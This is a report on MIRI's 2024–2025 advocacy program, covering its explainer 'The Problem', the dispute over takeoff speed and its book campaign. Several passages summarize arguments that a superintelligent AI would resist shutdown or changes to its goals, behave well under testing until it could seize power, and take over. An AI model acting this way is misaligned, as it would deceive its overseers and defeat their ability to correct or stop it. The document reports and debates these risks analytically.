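# MIRI's public-advocacy and communications program, 2024–2025

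## Why MIRI turned to public advocacy, and its 2024 plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known mainly for its research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Since 2024 it has worked mainly on trying to persuade governments and the public to stop the most advanced AI development worldwide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its chief executive, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In MIRI's strategy update of early 2024, Soares's successor,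 Malo Bourgon, wrote that the organization no longer expected the field to solve alignment before smarter-than-human AI arrived, and that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of the staff even more pessimistic. But politicians and the public had listened more readily than MIRI expected. A March 2023 article in *TIME*, in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that December, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely AI was to lead to doomsday.

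MIRI now asks for a worldwide, enforced halt to development toward artificial superintelligence (ASI) until that development can proceed safely. ASI means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities. Two of MIRI's governance researchers, Barnett and Scher, warned in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that reaching the necessary understanding might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research toward ASI, while people keep the safe applications they already have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. MIRI therefore also asks for a nearer-term step, an off switch,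 meaning the monitoring, legal powers and chain of command that would let governments stop frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) if they chose to. Governments could build one without first agreeing that the world needs a halt, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Barnett and Scher paper advises starting there if a halt is not yet feasible. The name misleads some listeners, and Bourgon told a Canadian House of Commons committee that "branding is hard" and that an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development (testimony on openparliament.ca).

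Bourgon's 2024 update called policy work "very unlikely to save us", but recommended it because every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, attached a dissent arguing that research was still what MIRI did best over the medium and long term, and that there was a greater shortage of technical arguments for government scientists and AI companies than of philosophical ones for the public. One reader replied to the post that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds, so their lack of success was weak evidence that further research would fail. The reader added that conceptual breakthroughs such as special relativity tend to look out of reach until somebody makes one.

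The lack of progress in alignment research proves little, but MIRI's argument depends only on alignment being solved later than dangerous AI arrives. In a fall 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. A solution to alignment within ten years, if possible, might come just in time or just too late. That is a poor bet if being late means extinction, and MIRI's leaders thought the odds were much worse. At the end of June 2024, the Agent Foundations team, MIRI's theoretical alignment group, left to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would produce results soon enough.

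### The May 2024 communications strategy

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published the plan for its public work on May 29, 2024. She argued that politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive would probably end up as an ineffective compromise. The one way she saw to avoid this was for the people voting to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI therefore put getting them to understand ahead of any particular bill. It wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, rather than shift it, so that people could propose policies in public that would otherwise be dismissed as extreme.

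The main audience was policymakers and their staff, because they can enact the laws. Duleba expected that reaching them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient. Some of them cannot check MIRI's claims and rely on advisers, so MIRI also wanted to reach advisers, particularly people with national-security experience who think carefully about risk. It did not expect to convince most of the officially recognized AI experts, or think it needed to. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please their constituents, and because discussion helps even an unpopular measure. Most of the material for these audiences would be introductory. MIRI wanted technical readers for other reasons. They were already its most committed advocates and the least likely to fall for a charismatic campaign in the other direction, and Duleba considered them the only audience able to test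 MIRI's reasoning.

The appeal to voters is in some tension with the premise about understanding. A senator who backs a halt because constituents demand one may not understand the argument for it and, on Duleba's account of politics, is likely to bargain the halt away. MIRI presumably hoped that public concern would put the subject on the agenda and that direct persuasion would then supply the understanding, but it did not spell this out in the plan.

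Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying well inside the Overton window and protecting MIRI's credibility by not sounding weird. MIRI declined for three reasons. First, plenty of organizations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so no one was taking the candid approach. Second, Duleba thought that audiences know when someone is manipulating them and have gone numb to it. Third, and probably most important according to Duleba, nobody would take a step as drastic as a worldwide shutdown without having heard the whole case for it. Duleba accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but counted on a reputation for straight talk to help MIRI withstand that.

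These reasons rested on private conversations and judgments about audiences, not on data, and people who brief politicians still disagree about whether bluntness works on them. The argument from the size of the request seems the strongest of the three, but it applies only to groups that want something this large. An organization lobbying for incident reporting, for example, could fully accept the argument and still choose diplomacy.

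MIRI had so far tried op-eds, podcasts and press interviews. Duleba found their effect hard to measure, and so proposed to keep using all of them and to add books, videos and possibly film. The plan divided this output into what MIRI called "rock" content, which is durable material such as websites, explainers and books, and "wave" content, which is short-lived material that responds to the news, such as interviews and social media posts. Each kind was meant to lead people to the other. For example, someone who has never thought about extinction from AI might see a MIRI guest on a talk show (wave), look MIRI up, and find its website or a book (rock). Now better informed and more worried, they might subscribe to the newsletter or follow MIRI on social media, and then keep seeing reminders in their feed (wave).

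Duleba called these tactics pretty standard. Drawing the cycle helped the team look for the places where it was losing people, and it found work to do almost everywhere. The team put rock content first because it would stay useful longest. The old website showed the need for this content, since it had outdated features and did not suit the new focus. A talk-show viewer who went looking for more would have found little meant for newcomers.

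MIRI was exploring three products to fix this. A new website would make the basic case to people new to the subject and establish MIRI's credibility. A "short, powerful book" would address general readers. This became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, published in 2025. A detailed online reference would cover the nuance and complexity that a popular book has to leave out, so that readers could look up responses to their objections.

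Duleba also said the team would not invest in grassroots advocacy, protests or demonstrations, because these did not suit its strengths and other groups were already pursuing them. Some staff did take part in protests as individuals. In March 2026, however, MIRI's newsletter publicized a San Francisco march for a conditional pause in frontier AI research, where Soares planned to speak.

The team also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities. Others did that work, and Duleba argued that the capabilities MIRI feared most could not really appear in a demo until it was too late. Nor would the team try to raise Yudkowsky's profile, "quite the opposite," because MIRI already had more demand for his time and energy than he could meet and wanted to find another spokesperson. This part of the plan was hard to keep to. The three media appearances the team highlighted from 2024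 were all Yudkowsky's, and the next year's campaign centered on a book he had co-written, although Soares shared the interviews.

### Hiring, and MIRI's verdict on 2024

Staffing was the main constraint. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* counted two people at the start of that year: Rob Bensinger, who had largely done the work alone since 2014, and Duleba, who had been full-time since September 2023. Three hires followed. Harlan Stewart joined in February, and Stewart's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described earlier work teaching math and programming and doing research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Howe and Joe Rogero joined as writers in late April. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described Howe as a longtime supporter with a background in education and Rogero as a former reliability engineer who had led courses for BlueDot Impact, which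 teaches AI safety. The pool of candidates was small because Duleba wanted people who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and already shared MIRI's outlook. The team was most willing to compromise on outlook, because it thought explaining AI risk to a good writer was easier than explaining good writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI.

In late 2024 Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, already at MIRI, took over some of the job. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time employees on the team, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The March 2026 newsletter reported growth "from 5 people to 13". It probably left Yudkowsky and Soares out of both figures, which would explain why it started from five rather than seven. Both men had other roles, and when Duleba became communications lead in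 2023, she had named them among the colleagues the lead would work with.

MIRI added eight people in about three months, the most it had hoped for. Its December 2025 hiring notice had sought two to eight people, including a social media manager, a media outreach director and an analyst to track "what is actually working". The December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, but an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), this roughly tripled its reserves and let it hire with much more confidence.

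At the end of 2024, the program's first year, MIRI posted an update. A reader complained that it gave barely any details about what the organization had done, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of the communications team agreed that the post was light on details. MIRI had put much of its energy that year into "revving up", which meant hiring, starting new teams, moving to a larger office and preparing rock content to announce later. The staff member also thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

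Howe wrote in an early 2025 recap that the new website had missed its planned 2024 launch dates, partly because of trouble with web developers and changes of strategy but mostly because the text was so hard to write. Some of the team were disappointed by how little public writing they had produced. The underlying problem was a disagreement about readers. MIRI's senior people knew the many ways clever, technically minded people get its arguments wrong, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. An August retreat resolved some of it. To address what remained, Rogero tried out services for rapid message testing and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI, which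 produced hypotheses that still needed testing at the end of the year.

Howe concluded that nobody on the team had expected much output so soon, because the first year was meant for "building capacity". That is generous given the missed launch dates, though the book and other long projects were under way and MIRI could not yet show them. For 2025, the team planned instead to publish on time even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

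## The website explainers and the online supplement

Staff disagreement about what ordinary readers would follow was a major obstacle to finishing the text, the hardest part of the new website. To gather evidence, Duleba wrote up MIRI's collective view of how its argument fits together and how people respond to it, then tried to check that account in her long conversations. Her example inspired some colleagues to hold similar conversations with their own contacts. Howe wrote that Duleba had "some success", but gave no sample sizes or results for these conversations or for Rogero's rapid message tests. As far as an outsider can tell, the explainers are based mostly on the staff's own judgment of their readers.

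The team's standards also slowed the writing. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* (2024), Howe, who had taught high school English for nineteen years before joining MIRI, listed things the team would not do. It would not knowingly use a weak argument, invent explanations for things it did not understand, or sound more or less alarmed than the situation warranted. Howe also wrote that if MIRI asks for an international halt that might last decades, it does so because it thinks nothing less will do, and nobody should take the request as an opening bid for milder regulation.

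Howe found these rules hardest to keep when writing for people who would not work through dense passages of precise terms. Such readers are used to marketing, so if MIRI writes engagingly, they may assume it is selling something, discount its claims and look for hidden motives. In a reply to a reader, Howe said MIRI was still debating whether to appeal to feelings at all, since many intellectuals assume that people can't be impartial about a subject they have feelings about. Howe suspected that people would need some human warmth before they acted.

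MIRI soft-launched the site in February 2025 with a short briefing and a much longer explainer, *The Problem* (2025). Bensinger wrote most of the explainer, Howe made major contributions, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The team wrote it independently of the forthcoming book. On August 5, MIRI reposted the explainer on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers debate.

### The five claims of *The Problem*

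MIRI's *The Problem* begins by claiming that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and could outplay everyone after three days, without seeing any human games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain, because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AI can also help to improve AI, and each improvement may speed up the next. MIRI concludes that AI as general as a person would probably lead to ASI quickly. Other safety researchers mostly disputed how quickly this would happen.

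Next, MIRI argues that ASI would very likely behave as if it had goals. By this it means that the system would keep changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it had anything like human desires. The example for lay readers is Stockfish, the top chess program, which never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy but changes its tactics at once when the opponent blocks a plan. MIRI argues that any long project in an unpredictable world requires the same persistence and flexibility. A system good at getting around obstacles would also have reason to get around people who tried to switch it off or change its goal. It would not need a survival instinct to do this, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system is still running.

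MIRI linked ChatGPT's apparent lack of goals to its weakness at long tasks such as large engineering projects. That description is now out of date, because AI agents have completed such projects with a single engineer supervising. The Stockfish example is also limited. Stockfish has exactly the goal its programmers intended, so it shows why a determined opponent is dangerous but gives no reason to think developers will get the goal wrong.

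The third claim provides that reason. Developers "grow" modern AI systems rather than designing them. They write a learning algorithm, the algorithm adjusts a huge network of numbers until the network performs well on the training data, and nobody fully understands how the finished network does it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has compared this to designing the principle of evolution. MIRI extends the comparison, arguing that natural selection favored whatever spread an organism's genes but produced people who like sweet and fatty food, rather than people who care above all about spreading their genes. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to work similarly, leaving an AI with rough stand-ins for the intended goal that diverge from it as the AI grows more capable.

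Good behavior in training would not show that this had been avoided. MIRI writes that training a tiger not to eat its trainer teaches it to associate certain actions with certain results, but does not make it care whether the trainer lives. Tests of behavior have the same weakness, because a system that intended to seize power would have strong reason to behave well until it could. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether a person would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching.

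*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, praised the tiger analogy as a framing of the worry but suggested that dog training was a slightly better comparison for how AI training would work in a few years. Dogs have a much better record than tigers of staying loyal in new situations. The blogger did not think this was enough to make anyone safe. Still, MIRI's conclusion depends heavily on which animal AI resembles, and the analogy cannot establish that, so MIRI has to rely on its argument from evolution.

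MIRI's fourth claim is that an ASI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, even if it did not hate people. Almost any goal takes energy and matter, including the air, water and sunlight that people depend on, and people could threaten an ASI by building a second one with different goals. Waste heat from an ASI's industry might make the Earth uninhabitable in any case. To convey the imbalance of power, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two hundred years of work every week. MIRI grants that slow experiments would hold such a nation back, but expects it to plan around them, as space probe designers do when they replace expensive tests with cheap simulations.

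Some economists' reasoning points to a better outcome, because the law of comparative advantage holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading. After the automobile was invented, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

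Finally, MIRI claims governments can still prevent this by halting progress toward ASI, starting with an off switch. MIRI hoped the off switch would attract wider support than a full ban because it would also help with smaller accidents, such as bots spreading misinformation during a public health emergency.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. The essay contains no calculation behind this figure, and the researchers it quotes in support gave lower or vaguer estimates. Hinton once said 10% within twenty years and another time said more than 50%. Jan Leike, then leading an alignment team at OpenAI, put it between 10% and 90% in August 2023. A reader of *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* had already argued that MIRI would be more credible if it reported the spread of expert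 opinion, since a 50% chance of everyone dying is alarming enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI speaks for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus. That is a fair answer on honesty, but a newcomer could follow all five arguments without learning why the figure is 90% rather than 40%.

### The dispute over speed

When MIRI's *The Problem* appeared on LessWrong, one sentence drew most of the criticism. In a passage on how people overrate human ability, MIRI wrote that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, asked for a citation. He thought the sentence was false for Go, chess, math, essay writing, coding and recognizing a dog in a picture.

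A defender writing from MIRI's side agreed that the sentence was "decidedly hyperbolic." The defender noted that chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman, and that Go programs took about eight years from 2009. The defender saw some merit in the exaggeration, since some readers would lose interest in a milder version. The defender also argued that the change can feel sudden on a narrow task, because a program that recognizes dogs accurately enough for some purpose is also faster and cheaper than a person and never gets tired. Even so, the defender drafted a replacement in which people usually become unable to compete within "a handful of years" of AI rivaling professionals. After a critic pointed out that MIRI had exaggerated on the point where other safety researchers most disagreed with it, the defender became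 more inclined to rewrite the sentence.

The sentence was still on MIRI's website in September 2026, more than a year later. The site's wording about Go is a little milder than the LessWrong version because it omits "vastly", but the disputed sentence is the same in both. Keeping it there is hard to reconcile with the team's rule against knowingly using flawed arguments.

The critics cared because a gap of several years between roughly human-level AI and ASI would change the conditions under which people build ASI. Everyone would see far more clearly that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study the human-level systems to learn when an AI starts to turn against its developers, and could use those systems for alignment research or to guard against stronger ones. One critic put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, and thought a three-year gap made a takeover about three times less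 likely.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, made a narrower complaint. He argued that an explainer that leaves out those years is missing steps, even if humanity would certainly waste them, because many of the thoughtful people who disagree with MIRI disagree about whether those years would make things okay. A staff member who had edited the essay replied that the speed of progress was not among the intended audience's top objections, and that raising it only to say that fast and slow progress probably end the same way would waste space in a brief introduction. A critic answered that ordinary readers could easily grasp the difference between a few years of human-level AI and a sudden superintelligence. A similar disagreement about readers had hampered the team's writing in 2024, but this time outsiders took part. Shlegeris seems to have had the stronger argument, since an essay of several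 thousand words had room for two sentences on the subject.

Yudkowsky joined the thread to argue that extra years would not remove the central difficulty. Suppose a city is raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. The dragon's keepers can learn from their mistakes only while it is too weak to destroy the city. At some point they have to rely on those lessons with a dragon that could kill them all, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. Raising a hundred dragons with different owners would not help.

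Shlegeris accepted that nobody could remove all the risk, but said this did not show that the lessons would probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also separated two things that the dragon combines, an AI's willingness to turn on people and its ability to win. If AIs started plotting long before they could succeed, researchers could catch them and test remedies. If they became more capable than people long before they started plotting, they could help solve the problem. He saw no strong reason for both changes to come at nearly the same time, especially if developers were trying to prevent it.

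Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the stage at which failures are survivable and the stage at which they are not. Researchers notice twelve of these changes from early signs and find six more by searching. In this example, two-thirds of their solutions still work despite the six changes they missed, the other third fail, and everyone dies. Another reader objected that good safeguards overlap, so having two-thirds of them working might be plenty. Shlegeris doubted that so many things would change at once, because machine learning does not usually advance so abruptly.

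Another commenter gave a better reason for worry, that an advanced AI would know whether it had a real chance to take over. Engineers would face a similar problem if a satellite ran different software in test mode and launch mode, and they could test only the first. The board-game comparison in *The Problem* makes the same point. Shlegeris agreed that the frightening case was an AI acting against its developers, and wanted to use the earlier period to make sure that the AI was not doing so. So the essay's argument can hold if progress is slow, but only if researchers fail to find or fix hostile goals in the years they have. MIRI thinks they would fail, but many other researchers think they have a decent chance of success, and newcomers would not learn that from the essay.

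The case for a halt also depends on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky granted that if the optimists were right about the technical side, a couple more years to test their solutions might be a smaller burden than a worldwide shutdown, though he expected AI companies to fail with or without the extra time. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, a more hopeful blog post, gave about 70% odds that researchers already had the basic ideas needed for alignment, and 85% odds that, before any AI could conquer the world, one would convince most voters that AI was a bigger concern than nuclear weapons. It argued that a halt should therefore become easier to get as AI approaches the human level, and that an early one might push development onto a black market or lead to a faster and less careful race when it ended. Yet it called an off switch the most urgent policy task, which is the kind of support MIRI had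 hoped the idea would attract.

### The online supplement

During the LessWrong exchange, a critic asked why MIRI could not discuss the strongest counterarguments and explain why it rejected them. The editor answered that a separate resource, already 200,000 words long, would do this, and that *The Problem* was only an "opening argument". The editor almost certainly meant the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which contains questions, answers and longer discussions on the book's website. MIRI arranged the supplement by the book's chapters so that readers can look up objections as they occur to them while reading. Readers can also submit their own questions.

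One entry for chapter 13, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, addresses the objection that politicians will never take extinction seriously. The explainer *The Problem* mentions a Senate forum and a warning from the UN secretary-general but does not answer that objection, which is a serious gap because its argument ends in a call for a worldwide ban.

The entry answers that a growing number of politicians already do, and it consists mostly of quotations from them. One US politician called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another feared that the race to be first in AI was "the race to be the first to lose control". Many of the quotations come from the summer of 2025, after the book had gone to print, and from both US parties. MIRI adds that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the threat, which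 was also Duleba's premise in 2024.

The quotations answer the question in the title, but they are weaker evidence that politicians would vote for a halt. The politician who mentioned Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, was objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Another said nobody knows how far off human-level AI is, and asked for work on its economic and social effects. MIRI did not count the officials who dismiss the danger, so the list cannot show how common the quoted views are.

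## The 2025 book campaign and how its reach was measured

The communications team's "singular goal" in 2025, as MIRI put it in its December hiring notice, was a successful launch for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares had found that blunt warnings were working in private meetings with elected officials in Washington, and told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book. Soares wrote in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that a clear and successful book with a media tour might push the subject into the mainstream. The team gave some of its other work less attention to focus on the launch.

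Little, Brown published the book on September 16. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, much as MIRI does in *The Problem*, that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly have goals its developers did not choose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They call for the same worldwide halt, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

### Endorsements and pre-orders

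The campaign began with endorsements, which mattered more than usual because of the book's title. A commenter on Bourgon's post announcing some of them, *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, wrote that such a title makes people check whether the author is a crank, and that praise from well-known people who aren't cranks settles the question quickly. Bourgon had expected far fewer people to publicly back such a blunt title. The endorsers listed in MIRI's summer newsletter included the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke and Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised the Obama administration on nuclear security.

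Soares treated the endorsements as evidence that people respond well to bluntness, and explained how selective they were. Emails to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, although some of them praised the book privately. Many media personalities said they did not endorse books but invited the authors onto their shows. Nearly everyone the authors reached through some distant personal connection responded well, and most gave a solid endorsement. The authors tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

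The clearest count covers national security professionals. Soares thought the authors had approached only seven. Five gave strong praise, one had no time, and Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave a qualified statement. That is a high success rate, and with only seven people Soares is unlikely to have forgotten many refusals. But he did not explain how the authors chose the seven, and anyone looking for endorsements would start with people who seemed sympathetic. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) also left out this qualification when it gave "a retired three-star general", apparently Shanahan, as an example of its strong endorsements.

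Soares concluded that many people who understand the danger, especially those working in Washington, were being too timid. He had disagreed about this with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend thought the bill might have become law if its backers had watered it down a little more. Soares thought its modesty had hurt it, because nobody who believed that everyone was about to die would ask for annual reports. The endorsements surprised the friend, who described them as "slightly breaking" a mental model of the Overton window but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

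The friend's caution seems right. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a halt, and some of those whose reactions Soares counted as encouraging had only agreed that people should discuss the issue. The endorsements do show that respected people would publicly support a book with a frightening title, which is more than MIRI had expected. But without a milder book for comparison, they don't show that bluntness won those people over.

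MIRI next sought pre-orders. Bestseller lists generally count these as sales in the week of publication, so months of buying can lift a book onto a list as soon as it comes out. Soares told supporters that a place on the lists would affect whether the book got national attention, and asked them to keep up the previous month's pace for another two and a half months. MIRI offered buyers two online events: a conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, and a question session with both of the book's authors. It also invited supporters to enter an advertisement design contest.

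The appeal seems to have worked, as MIRI wrote in March 2026 that without its supporters the book "might never have gotten on" the *New York Times* list. It then asked them to do the same for *The AI Doc*, a documentary whose makers had interviewed two MIRI staff. The filmmakers told MIRI they had sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, a good result for a documentary, but MIRI thought the film had not reached critical mass.

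### Interviews and videos

MIRI had done much less media work in 2024. In a newsletter from early 2025, it reported one podcast appearance, a long conversation between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. By the end, Wolfram was still unconvinced that AI would cause extinction, but he was open to persuasion. By the summer of 2025, Soares had given an interview on Fox News and Bourgon had appeared on Liv Boeree's podcast.

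The book brought many more invitations. Yudkowsky and Soares discussed it on mainstream channels including the BBC and ABC. MIRI's favorites among the interviews included *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, the political program *Breaking Points* and a conversation with the YouTube educator Hank Green. Another was *The World Unpacked*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Its host, Jon Bateman, introduced Soares as "one of the world's leading AI doomers", and they discussed whether the United States and China could agree to a worldwide freeze.

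Soares became the second spokesperson Duleba had wanted, but he was already MIRI's president, so the campaign did little to bring in new spokespeople. In December MIRI was still looking for more, and in its hiring notice it encouraged any national media figure "worth $500k/yr" to get in touch.

Independent video makers also covered the book. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video about the book's disaster scenario and main arguments, and the YouTube channel Rational Animations based one on the chapter about why alignment is so difficult. MIRI wanted more work like this because its staff had the impression that people were more receptive when they heard about the problem from sources they already trusted. For 2026, it therefore planned to produce less new content and help others use what it had.

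### What the rankings and view counts show

MIRI reported that the book had reached number 8 and number 7 on the *New York Times* bestseller list. The book held both positions at the same time, on different lists. It was eighth in hardcover nonfiction and seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post whose title uses the book's initials. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), a copy of the *Times* hardcover list dated October 5, also has it in eighth place.

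One reader of the LessWrong post asked what a place on the list meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. Sales data from Circana BookScan, which collects them from American booksellers, offer a partial answer. The book was not in BookScan's top ten hardcover nonfiction titles for its launch week (Publishers Weekly, 2025). This is consistent with eighth place on the *Times* list, because half of those ten were cookbooks, diet advice or self-help, which the *Times* ranks separately.

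The title in ninth place, a collection of essays by the historian David McCullough, sold about 9,200 copies that week, judging by the running totals in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book must have sold fewer. A week later it was outside the top 25, and the 25th title sold 3,694 copies. So the book probably sold fewer than 13,000 hardcovers in the United States in its first two weeks. Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers*, which topped the same *Times* list, sold about 37,000 in its first week.

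These figures exclude e-books, audiobooks and foreign sales, which may have made up a large share of the total for a book with a technical following. Translations had appeared in seven languages by mid-2026. Publishers Weekly listed the book at 75,000 copies before its release, but that appears to be the announced print run, not a count of sales.

The bestseller lists therefore do not show that a large part of the public had read the book. The book needed no more than about nine thousand hardcover buyers in a week to reach them, and an unknown share of those buyers already agreed with MIRI. The pre-order drive could still serve its purpose, which was to get attention. Another LessWrong reader noted that bookstores give the list some weight, so a place on it can persuade them to stock more copies.

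MIRI also reported that the authors' interviews and appearances had received "millions of views". This is the best evidence that the campaign reached people outside MIRI's circle, because Klein, Harris and Green all had large audiences of their own. But the figure is very imprecise. MIRI did not break it down by program, and a total of views counts the same person again for each interview and gives a one-minute view the same weight as a complete one.

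Still, far more people probably saw an interview than bought the book in its first weeks. Duleba's plan depended on those viewers moving on to the durable material. MIRI's December appeal did not report how many had visited the book's website, read the online supplement or subscribed to the newsletter. Those numbers would have been a more direct test of the plan than total views.

*The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible put the book on their lists of the year's best. Such lists reflect the opinions of a few editors, though they can bring a book new readers. MIRI acknowledged that reviewers were often polarized. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called it "tendentious and rambling" and wrote that its authors were earnest but simply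 wrong, and had not made a scientific case.

Another hostile review came from closer to MIRI's own circles, in *Asterisk*, a magazine associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Clara Collier argued there that MIRI's story had barely changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky was describing AI systems that people would code by hand, whereas today's systems learn from human writing and might pick up some human values from it. A MIRI employee answered that the type of AI had never been central to the argument, and that growing systems instead of designing them made matters worse. The employee also said the online supplement had already addressed the point about human writing.

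That answer explains why MIRI did not change its conclusion, but it makes much of the case depend on material that most people who bought the book or watched an interview will never open. MIRI also could not learn from any of the reviews what ordinary readers had understood, although the purpose of the campaign was to help them understand.

### The cost, and a donor's questions

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 across the whole organization, including its governance research. Its annual spending in earlier years had ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million. MIRI did not report the book's cost separately, but said that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it had earned. MIRI had expected this, since the book was meant to raise an alarm, not to make money. For 2026 it projected a budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach.

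In December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of about $6 million, the amount it still needed to have two years of spending in reserve. It raised $3.4 million, the most it had ever raised in a fundraiser. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had promised to match the first $1.6 million, gave the rest. MIRI counted 195 new donors, who gave 38% of the individual donations. Some of them may have come to MIRI through the book, but after six years without a fundraiser, many of the donors would probably have been new anyway.

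In the appeal, MIRI wrote that it was early to assess the book's impact with confidence, but that it saw "promising signs". It said that news coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the issue, and that members of Congress had told MIRI the book had influenced them. Apart from the news coverage, these signs came from MIRI's own conversations. AI was also improving quickly during the same months, which would have made people more worried even without the book.

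MIRI knew it needed better evidence and hoped to hire an analyst to supply it. In its hiring notice, MIRI gave the example of a staff member testing half a dozen metaphors for one common confusion and sharing the one that people grasp best. An analyst would have been more useful before the launch, when they could have surveyed people who had not yet heard of the book.

MIRI also posted the appeal on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom want to know what each donation achieves. One reader asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee replied that the organization wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. The employee wrote that some donors would accept mostly failures and a few spectacular successes, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known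 result should give less of their money to MIRI.

The reader was not satisfied, objecting that other charities also changed direction and ran varied projects but still had to explain to donors what had worked. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had been big successes and how MIRI could tell. The employee, giving a personal opinion, named the book and the work of the former Agent Foundations team as "slam dunks", and said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also offered some lessons, including that projects need an owner with a clear vision, but conceded that these might not be much use to an outsider.

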